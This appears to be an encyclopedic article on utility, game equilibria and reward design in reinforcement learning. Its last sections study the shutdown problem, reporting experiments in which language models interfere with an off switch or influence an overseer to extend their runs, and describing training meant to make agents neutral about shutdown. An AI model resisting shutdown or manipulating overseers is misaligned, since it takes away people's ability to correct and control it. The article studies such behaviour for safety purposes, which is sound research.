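# Game-theoretic and equilibrium assumptions in reinforcement learning and multi-agent AI design

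## What utility maximisation and equilibrium mean

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A warehouse robot, for example, might receive a point for each parcel it delivers. Multi-agent AI deals with programs that interact with one another or with people. Much of the research in both fields uses one or both of two assumptions from economics and game theory. The first is that an agent maximises a numerical payoff. The second is that agents that affect one another settle into an equilibrium, a state in which none of them can increase its payoff by changing only its own behaviour.

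The idea of maximising expected utility goes back at least to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, but the general mathematical treatment of both assumptions dates from the mid-twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general mathematical form in 1944, and the mathematician John Nash did most to extend it, starting in 1950. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley added games whose state changes during play, and most multi-agent learning research now uses that form.

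### From preferences to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from an agent's choices between lotteries rather than from utility. A lottery is an option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. They asked when one number per outcome would be enough to reproduce all the agent's choices, and found that this works when the choices satisfy four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lays out in full.

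An agent has complete preferences if, given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Her preferences are transitive if, whenever she likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, she also likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if she ranks A, B and C from worst to best, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain. Independence means that if she likes B at least as much as A, then for any third prize C and probability p, she likes "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C".

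Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

Expected utility is the average value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. To show where the values come from, the encyclopedia uses the example of someone who ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. We set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then offer her a gamble between those two and raise the probability of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the gamble and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

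The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, and the same choices would follow. Utility in this sense is like temperature, in that its zero and unit can be chosen freely. Calling one outcome twice as good as another is therefore meaningless, and one person's 3 can't be compared with another person's 3 without a further assumption.

Each axiom has its doubters. A sensible person might be unable to say whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, and then her preferences are incomplete. Many people say they would refuse any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars, which violates continuity, though the same people would risk crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. A well-known defence of transitivity considers someone who rates B at least as highly as A and C at least as highly as B,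 yet strictly prefers A to C. She will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, so she ends up with A again but less money.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais devised a test of it in the early 1950s, and one version uses lotteries with a hundred tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 for certain, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people choose the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the $2,500 option in the second. No utility function fits both preferences, because the first implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies the reverse. Theorists still disagree about whether people who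 choose this way are making a mistake, and about whether every rational agent must satisfy the axioms.

The theorem places no limit on what the outcomes are, so a utility function can rank them by how many strangers get a meal, and an agent who maximises that function is not selfish in any ordinary sense. The agent also does not need to calculate. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson redefined utility as, roughly, whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable, and many theorists keep to that reading because they want one theory to cover a person, a bee and a firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this reading, "agents maximise utility" is true by definition. Experiments therefore cannot refute it, although they can show that the theory is little help in describing people.

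### Rewards over time

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took preferences as given and derived a number from them, whereas the designer of a learning system writes the number first and the training process produces behaviour to match. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) uses this approach when it defines rational agents as those that take the actions that maximise their expected cumulative reward. Whether a designer can write every goal as such a number is a separate dispute.

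The standard setting for a single agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the agent can ignore how it got there. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The agent's score, its return, is the discounted sum of its rewards:

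G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait two steps for a reward of 2. Waiting is worth 2γ², which is 1.62 when γ is 0.9 and 0.72 when γ is 0.6. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, and two agents with the same rewards can have different best policies if their γ differs.

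To find the best policy when the rules are known, a programmer can use an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of a state, V(s), is the most the agent can expect to collect from there on:

V(s) = the highest, over all actions a, of [ R(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state ]

The programmer starts with any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the equation to every state. The guesses converge on the true values, and the best policy is to take the highest-scoring action in each state.

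A Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, extends a Markov decision process to several agents. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions and a separate reward for each agent, and transition probabilities. The rewards and the next state depend on what all the agents do. With one agent, the Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, and with a single state it becomes a repeated game. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards, so the agents' interests may partly conflict and partly coincide.

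Bellman's method relied on the agent having a best policy, as a lone agent does. When there are several agents, each has only a best response, the policy that earns it the most given what the others do, and the others may be adjusting too. Nash proposed looking for a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. Such a set is called a Nash equilibrium, and every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players may randomise.

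### Matching pennies

Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Anna wins a point from Ben if the coins match, and Ben wins a point from Anna if they differ. Anna's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Anna: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because in every cell the loser would gain by switching. Suppose instead that Anna shows heads with probability p. Her expected payoff is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if Ben shows heads, and 1 − 2p if he shows tails. Unless p is 1/2, one of these is negative, and Ben, if he is clever, will choose the side that produces it. If p is 1/2, both are zero. Anna can therefore guarantee herself an average payoff of zero against any opponent by tossing her coin fairly. No other policy guarantees as much, so zero is her minimax payoff.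 The same reasoning applies to Ben, and when both toss fairly neither gains by changing, so the pair of fair tosses is also the Nash equilibrium.

In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the policies with the best worst-case guarantee are exactly the equilibrium policies. Equilibrium is unusually attractive in these games because a player can secure that guarantee without knowing anything about the opponent.

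This guarantee protects a player from losing on average, but it doesn't help her exploit an opponent's mistakes. If Ben shows heads 60% of the time, Anna could win an average of 0.2 points a round by always showing heads, while tossing a fair coin would still earn her nothing on average. Avoiding losses on average is therefore not enough to win tournaments against fallible people. Shoham and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to pick each throw a third of the time. They describe a championship in Toronto in October 2005 with 495 entrants, won by a lawyer who claimed to read opponents' minds, and remark that equilibrium players never win such events. They admit the example is partly humorous, and they expect two players who repeat the game for long enough to drift towards the equilibrium, especially if the players are computer programs.

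### The stag hunt

Two hunters each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, and each one's share is worth 4. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, and it is worth 3. The story comes from Rousseau, and the payoffs come from the philosopher Brian Skyrms's address *The Stag Hunt* (2001).

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
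|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, joining in gives a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for hunting a hare. If the other goes for a hare, hunting a hare gives 3, compared with 0 for hunting the stag. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are therefore equilibria, and the first is better for both players.

In a third equilibrium, both hunters randomise. A hunter who thinks the other will choose stag with probability p expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare. These are equal when p = 3/4, so if each hunts stag three-quarters of the time, neither can do better by changing. Each earns 3 on average, the same as from always hunting hare. This mixed equilibrium is precarious, since a hunter who believes p is slightly above 3/4 should always hunt stag, and one who believes it is slightly below should always hunt hare. It is most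 useful as a threshold, because hunting stag makes sense only for someone at least 75% confident that the other hunter will do the same. Someone with no idea what the other will do, who puts the chance at one half, expects 2 from stag and does better with hare.

When a game has several equilibria, the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach. This is the problem of equilibrium selection. Theorists have proposed tie-breaking principles such as payoff dominance, which favours the equilibrium with the higher payoff for everyone (here the stag), and risk dominance, which favours the one that is safer under uncertainty about the other player (here the hare). Hargreaves Heap (2017), in *Game Theory*, objects that neither principle has a clear connection to the axioms of rational choice, so a rational player has no obvious reason to rely on one instead of the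 other.

When reasoning alone doesn't determine which equilibrium people reach, history can. Hargreaves Heap imagines drivers at a crossing where someone must give way. Once a few people start yielding to the older driver, others do better by yielding too, whether or not they think age deserves priority. The result is a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, which persists because everyone expects it. Skyrms's own results are less encouraging. When people in his models meet at random, copy successful strategies and occasionally make mistakes, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare rather than stag. Stag hunters do well in his models when people can also learn whom to hunt with, and learn this faster than they change their strategies.

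Rationality alone is enough for players to reach equilibrium when each has an action that is best whatever the others do. In other games, even those with only one equilibrium, it does not guarantee that they will. Hargreaves Heap lists two further requirements. Each player must know that the others are rational, know that they know it, and so on. All players must also draw the same conclusions from the same facts. The second requirement seems to him false of people, since scientists with the same evidence routinely hold different theories.

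### The prisoner's dilemma

In the best-known game of all, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Skyrms uses these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting gives a player 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Since defecting is better either way, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Unlike in the stag hunt, trust does not help here, because even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does better by defecting.

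Players don't have to be selfish to face a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints, one anxious to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency asks each to nominate a city. It will give most if they name the same city, somewhat less if each names the other's, and least if each names her own. Neither saint cares about herself, but they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma comes from how the payoffs are arranged. If players cared enough about each other's results, their payoffs would be different, and they would be playing a different game.

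Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another, and that each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Skyrms calls the second plan Trigger. Two Trigger players average 7.5 each over the whole encounter, and two constant defectors average 5 each. When a constant defector meets a Trigger player, the defector gets 7 and the Trigger player 4. Each plan is therefore the best reply to itself, which makes the repeated dilemma a stag hunt, and Trigger is the better choice for a player who puts the chance of facing Trigger above two-thirds. The 0.6 enters the calculation exactly as the discount factor γ does. The folk theorem shows more generally that indefinitely repeated games generally have many equilibria, even where a single round has just one.

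### Noisy choice

People do not always pick the best option, and a model in which they never err will make nonsense of the data after one slip. The usual repair in AI is Boltzmann rationality, named after a formula in physics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning and alignment research. The probability of a choice c rises exponentially with its expected utility:

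P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all options makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the chooser picks the better option. If two options are worth 1 and 0, the chooser picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, approaching 100% as β grows without limit. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so β can only be interpreted relative to that unit. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

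The Boltzmann model has some theoretical backing. It is the maximum-entropy, or least committal, distribution that fits certain facts about observed behaviour, and it also describes an agent who must make an effort to find out which option is best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nonetheless want alternatives, mainly because human error is partly systematic. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and their choices depend on how the options are worded. A Boltzmann model treats these tendencies as random errors, so a system that uses it to infer what people want can infer the wrong thing.

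Applying the same idea to games gives the quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses noisily, with better actions more likely, and each player's expected payoffs take the others' noise into account. In equilibrium, every player's choice probabilities are the noisy response to everyone else's. The result can differ sharply from a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt above, with Boltzmann choice and β = 1, the only quantal response equilibrium has each hunter going for the stag about 6% of the time. Because either hunter may slip, the stag is riskier for both, so each becomes less likely to try it, which raises the risk further. At β = 5, where choices are less noisy, a second stable outcome appears in which both hunt stag about 99% of the time.

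### Prediction, prescription and training

Researchers use these assumptions in three different ways, and evidence against one use often doesn't count against another. Shoham and colleagues complained in 2006 that work on multi-agent learning mixed several distinct aims, often without stating any of them, which made results hard to judge. The prisoner's dilemma is enough to show how the three uses differ.

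As a prediction, "both will defect" is a claim about what people or programs do. In laboratory experiments, people tend to cooperate at first and learn to defect after some number of rounds, so the prediction is inaccurate early on and improves later. The Boltzmann model is also a prediction and should be judged by whether it fits behaviour.

If "defect" is meant as advice, people who ignore it do not prove it wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accordingly give separate arguments against expected utility as a description of people and as a standard of rationality. Advice to an agent among other learners also need not involve equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues argue that such an agent should aim for high reward against the kinds of opponent it is likely to meet, and that reaching an equilibrium is not a goal in itself.

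When the assumption is a training target, the designer chooses a reward or an equilibrium and adjusts the program until its behaviour comes close. The assumption need not be true of the program before training. Training may miss the target, and researchers dispute how often programs that learn side by side reach an equilibrium at all. The target may also be a bad one. Two programs that each learn perfectly to maximise their own payoff in the one-round dilemma will earn 2 apiece. A designer who controls both can avoid this by rewarding each with the sum of the two payoffs, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does. But if the programs belong to rival firms, either owner could raise its own payoff from 3 to 4 by retraining its program to defect against a cooperator. An outsider who wants cooperation then has to change the payoffs, for instance with fines or contracts.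 Economists call the study of how to do this mechanism design.

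## Whether every goal can be written as a reward to maximise

The designer of a reinforcement learning system has to express what she wants as a number for each step. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can treat "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as the maximisation of the expected total of a numerical signal that the agent receives. Taha quotes this claim, known as the reward hypothesis, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

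Sutton later co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed the stronger hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. Researchers had often given each ability its own goal, for example by treating social intelligence as the Nash equilibrium of a group of agents. Silver and colleagues instead expected the abilities to appear because they help an agent maximise a single reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises how long it survives has to see, learn and remember.

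Sutton's original hypothesis is about whether a reward can express every goal. It is easier to test than the 2021 claim about what a reward can produce, because mathematicians can ask exactly which goals have a reward that matches them.

### The condition on time

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories and between lotteries over histories. A history is the full sequence of what an agent observed and did. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility. A designer could then set the reward at each step to the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far.

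The trouble is that this payment may depend on everything that has ever happened, so nobody could work it out without a complete memory. Programmers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same experience t in front of each. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on t alone. In terms of utility:

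u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

When γ(t) is 1, for instance, an agent facing a coin toss between A and B is indifferent to whether t comes before A or before B.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

The value of a history is therefore its return, as in the previous section, except that the discount may now differ from step to step. A variable discount lets one theorem cover discounted rewards, undiscounted totals, long-run averages and tasks with separate episodes. The proof also comes with an efficient algorithm that builds the reward from the preferences.

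Sutton's hypothesis therefore holds for exactly the goals that satisfy the five axioms. The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary goals. Since γ(t) cannot be negative, earlier events cannot reverse a preference about what comes next. For example, someone who wants fish for dinner after eating meat for lunch, but meat for dinner after eating fish for lunch, violates the axiom.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

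Suppose a robot paints the left room and then the right, each either red or blue. Its owner wants the rooms to be different colours but does not mind which is red. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use an abstract version of this task, with two states and two actions, to prove that a Markov reward cannot express every clear goal.

Let the reward for the left room be a for red and b for blue, and for the right room c for red and d for blue, with any discount already included.

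| Left room | Right room | Total reward | Does the owner want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | a + d | yes |
| blue | red | b + c | yes |
| red | red | a + c | no |
| blue | blue | b + d | no |

The rewards for the two results the owner wants add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the rewards for the two she doesn't want. No choice of the four numbers can therefore make both good results score higher than both bad ones. The owner could reward only "red, then blue", but that goal is narrower than what she wants.

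The designer can solve the problem by adding the colour of the left room to the robot's state. The reward for painting the right room blue can then depend on whether the left one is red. Bowling and colleagues point out that the original task breaks their fifth axiom, and that Abel and colleagues later fixed the task in this way. So whether a goal has a Markov reward depends partly on what the designer counts as the state. Recording one colour adds little to the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a goal that depends on a long past could make the state too large to learn from.

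Attitudes to risk can raise the same difficulty. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. An owner who dislikes variation enough will want the agent to choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. The right choice depends on the first amount, so the state again has to record it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives general conditions under which Markov rewards can express risk-sensitive goals and goals with several objectives.

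In another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, the designer cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. No reward can separate two policies that differ only there. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, because they take a goal to be about what happens, and the two policies lead to identical histories. That seems reasonable for a robot in a known building, but less obviously so when safety is the concern, since a safety engineer may care a great deal about what a machine would do in an emergency that hasn't occurred.

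To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no matching reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A designer can use their algorithms to check quickly whether a reward exists for her task. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so the designer may need to know in advance where the agent will operate.

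### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote *Scalar reward is not enough* in response to Silver and colleagues. They accept that agents maximise something, but object to representing reward as a single number, or scalar. They think an agent should receive a vector, a list with a separate score for each objective.

Silver and colleagues said that a scalar can represent several objectives as a weighted combination. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums miss some good compromises. For example, a taxi might have three possible routes, scored for speed and comfort as (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If speed has weight w and comfort 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so the third route never has the highest total, even though a passenger who can't bear a zero for either speed or comfort would choose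 it.

This is a good argument against weighted sums, but it doesn't rule out every scalar reward. The designer could score each trip by the lower of its two numbers, which gives 0, 0 and 4 and selects the compromise. The taxi's state would then have to include running totals of speed and comfort, because the lower of two totals is not a sum of separate rewards for each step.

Strict priorities are harder to express as a single number. A taxi that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties prefers a slow, safe trip to a fast one with even a tiny chance of a crash. This violates continuity, so no utility function can represent its preferences. Few designers would want such a taxi, though, because it would always stay parked if driving carried any risk.

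Limits on an average are more common in engineering, and Bowling and colleagues show that they can break independence. Suppose a firm wants the most profit it can get while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above. Plan A has a profit of 1 and a margin of 0, plan B a profit of 3 and a margin of −1, and plan C a profit of 0 and a margin of 1. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Now suppose it must choose between two gambles, a coin toss between A and C or a coin toss between B and C. The A–C gamble has an average profit of 0.5 and an average margin of 0.5, while the B–C gamble has an average profit of 1.5 and an average margin of 0. Both respect the limit, so the firm prefers the B–C gamble, and this reversal violates independence.

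Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more goals than scalar rewards can, but reply that the extra goals always violate at least one axiom. This is an objection to vector rewards only if goals ought to obey the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same mathematics. It argues that a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis excludes any goal involving values she can't compare or trade off, and that she ought to know she is doing so.

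Vamplew and colleagues also make a practical argument that the theorems don't affect. Seeing separate scores lets an agent learn about each objective and adapt almost at once when their importance changes. It would have no basis for adapting if it had only ever seen the total. They cite animals as support. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, yet animals feel both hunger, which can wait for hours, and pain, which needs an immediate response.

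Vamplew and colleagues note that games with vector payoffs are not guaranteed to have a Nash equilibrium. A designer who replaces a single reward with a vector may therefore end up with a game that has none.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

One argument holds that any sufficiently capable agent will end up maximising expected utility, because an agent that does anything else will sometimes waste resources. If so, the designer's choice of goal would matter less. The usual evidence is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. The previous section used one against circular preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses them to defend transitivity, completeness and independence, and makes a weaker claim for continuity.

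Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. Consider an official who can't rank a literacy programme against a health programme. Adding $100 to the literacy budget does not settle the matter for her. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would tip the balance, so this is a real gap in her preferences. She does, of course, prefer the literacy programme with the $100 to the same programme without it. A trader can exploit the gap like this:

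1. The official starts with the literacy programme plus $100. The trader offers her the health programme in exchange. She has no preference against it, so she may accept.
2. The trader now offers her the literacy programme without the $100 in exchange for the health programme. Again she has no preference against it, so she may accept.
3. She is back with the literacy programme and has lost $100.

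An official with complete and transitive preferences would refuse one of the trades. If she ranked health below literacy plus $100, she would refuse the first trade. If she ranked health equal or higher, she would prefer it to literacy alone and refuse the second.

However, the official with the gap doesn't have to lose her money. Her preferences allow each trade but don't favour it, whereas someone with circular preferences wants every trade. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that she never choose an option she likes less than one she turned down earlier. She can still give up literacy plus $100 for the health programme, but she then refuses to swap the programme for literacy alone, and neither choice goes against her preferences.

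The pump therefore works only if the official ignores her first trade when she makes her second. Thornley thinks advanced AI probably won't ignore its earlier trades, and objects to people calling the conclusion a theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't show that an agent's preferences will satisfy the axioms.

Critics have replied that Thornley's policy in effect completes the official's preferences, because always refusing to swap health for literacy from now on is no different from preferring health. But her refusal depends on her past. Had she started with the health programme, she could have swapped it for literacy alone without breaking the policy, so no single ranking of the three options describes both cases. The critics can still make the weaker claim that she behaves as if she had picked one complete ranking at random at the start and followed it. The policy also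 becomes more restrictive as she trades, because each option she turns down rules out everything worse than it.

Sami Petersen has developed principles for agents with incomplete preferences who face a sequence of choices. Adam Bales has argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without acting as an expected-utility maximiser.

Gustafsson uses the money pump as a test of rationality, so it only matters that a clever trader could take the official's money, even if she never meets one. For the argument to predict that AI agents will have complete preferences, training would have to expose an agent to such trades often enough to change it, or the agent would have to notice the gap in its preferences and decide to close it. Even then, Thornley's policy would stop the losses just as well as a complete ranking. The argument is therefore good evidence that capable agents will avoid obvious waste,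 but weak evidence that their preferences will be complete.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley has tried to make use of such gaps. The shutdown problem is how to build a capable agent that will not stop people from turning it off. Thornley and others have proved that agents meeting certain conditions will often have a reason to prevent shutdown or to cause it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists Thornley's conditions, which include transitive preferences and planning by working backwards from the last decision, and notes that some philosophers reject each of these. But the basic idea is just that an agent has a reason to stay on if it expects to achieve more by doing so.

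All these theorems assume complete preferences. Thornley proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete in one respect. Such an agent may prefer one trajectory (a complete run ending in shutdown) to another of the same length, but it must have no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) call this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

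An agent that prefers a short run with two coins to a short run with one coin cannot be indifferent between each of these and the same long run, because transitivity would then make it indifferent between the two short runs. The agent therefore needs the kind of gap in its preferences that the official had, and no single utility function can describe such a gap.

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered both, and lacks a preference between them if it chooses at random. A POST agent that knows exactly what each action will lead to picks the length of its run at random, then does the best it can within that length.

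This might suggest that the agent would toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown in the real world. Thornley and colleagues reply that real actions lead to lotteries over run lengths, and that POST together with some further conditions implies a different rule for these. They call it neutrality, and it means that the agent will not pay any cost to make one length more likely and another less likely. For example, an agent might have these two options:

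| | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the off switch alone | 5 | 10 | 20% | 6 |
| Interfere with it | 4 | 9 | 80% | 8 |

An agent that maximises its expected score will interfere with the switch. According to Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a neutral agent ignores the probability of each length and adds up the scores. This gives 15 for leaving the switch alone and 13 for interfering, so the agent leaves it alone. In effect, it plans as though it could not influence when it will stop.

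### Training for randomness

An ordinary reward would not produce such an agent, because longer runs usually earn more. The replacement is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays a series of runs in the same small world, and in run number i the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

r(c) = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, since a perfect run of any length earns 1 before the other factor applies. The number of available lengths is k, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

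Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has made three long runs and one short one. In the fifth run, (i − 1)/k is 2, so choosing a long run would multiply the reward by 0.9¹, or 0.9, and choosing a short run would multiply it by 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't, because every run looks the same and it has no memory of the earlier ones. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as possible. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy with the highest expected return does this.

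The designers still train the agent by maximising a scalar reward. The reward depends on earlier runs that are hidden from the agent, and the policy that maximises it has no preference between run lengths.

Thornley and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small boards of squares. In one, a run lasts four steps unless the agent enters a square with a button that adds four more. The board has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and collects the coin worth 2 in a short run and the coin worth 3 in a long one. After 131,072 runs, the trained agents had learned to vary the length of their runs and still collect coins effectively. They had not needed many more runs than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

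Those agents trained and performed on the same board, so they could have memorised it. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 boards and tested them on 200 with designs they had never seen. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. They also measured neutrality, which is how evenly the agent chooses between lengths, with an even split between two scoring 1. With two different learning algorithms, the agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. On a single board, an agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score 0.75 for neutrality, so the choice was far from fixed but not even.

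Surprisingly, the DReST agents were 11% and 18% more useful on the test boards than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the agents from overfitting to the training boards. If so, the benefit may disappear where overfitting is not a problem.

### Tests on language models

A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* applies the method to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task and offered four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. Before training, the average probability of choosing a long run was 99.5% for Qwen and 78.9% for Llama. After training, it was 48.7% for Qwen and 50.2% for Llama on 500 prompts about new kinds of task, and both models almost never picked a bad run.

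The researchers then used 500 prompts of a kind not seen in training, similar to the off-switch table above. In these prompts, interfering with shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each run length.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of interfering | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts where interfering was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

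Training the models to choose randomly between guaranteed outcomes therefore partly carried over to choices between lotteries. The models had not simply become more random, since the probability of interfering fell well below 50%. But they still gave interfering a probability of between a fifth and a third, while a neutral agent would never interfere in these prompts.

The researchers also checked that the models were responding to the penalties for interfering. Qwen favoured interfering when it improved the score for each run length, and was close to indifferent when there was no penalty. Llama remained reluctant even when interfering was better on every count, so it may have learned something closer to avoiding interference with shutdown than to neutrality. That may be good for safety, but it differs from the behaviour the theory predicts.

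In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the prompts allowed the model to influence a human overseer to make a longer run more likely. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. All these tests gave the model the options, and the main ones also gave it the scores and probabilities. An agent working on a long project would have to estimate for itself the chance of shutdown, and might not recognise which of its actions affect that chance.

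Another weakness of Thornley's proposal, which its supporters acknowledge, is that POST doesn't prevent an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown, if doing so would help it in runs of every length. They reply that the easiest way for an AI to make another agent is to copy itself, and that the copies would be neutral too. A neutral agent would also not give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would have a better chance of noticing.

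### Whether language models have utility functions

A language model might develop a utility function over world events even though nobody trains it to have one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many scenarios and checked whether a single utility function could account for the choices. They also tested whether the models' choices between lotteries fitted expected utility. They report that more capable models make more coherent choices, and conclude that developers should study and adjust these emerging values directly, because correcting outward behaviour may not be enough.

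If the trend is real, it is some evidence against Thornley's expectation that advanced agents could keep gaps in their preferences. But a utility function fitted to a model's answers only summarises those answers. It doesn't show that the model would act on the same ranking when given real work. A choice between two options also doesn't reveal whether a model whose choices vary is indifferent between them or has a gap in its preferences. To find out, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly, as with the official's extra $100, and see whether the model then chose it reliably.

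The shutdown experiments also give reason to doubt that such preferences are stable. Before any special training, Qwen almost always chose long runs when the outcomes were certain. When the outcomes were lotteries, it chose an option that made a long run more likely and also raised the expected score with only 62% probability. One training pass through 2,048 prompts then removed its strong preference for long runs. However, these are small models, and larger ones should be more consistent according to Mazeika and colleagues.

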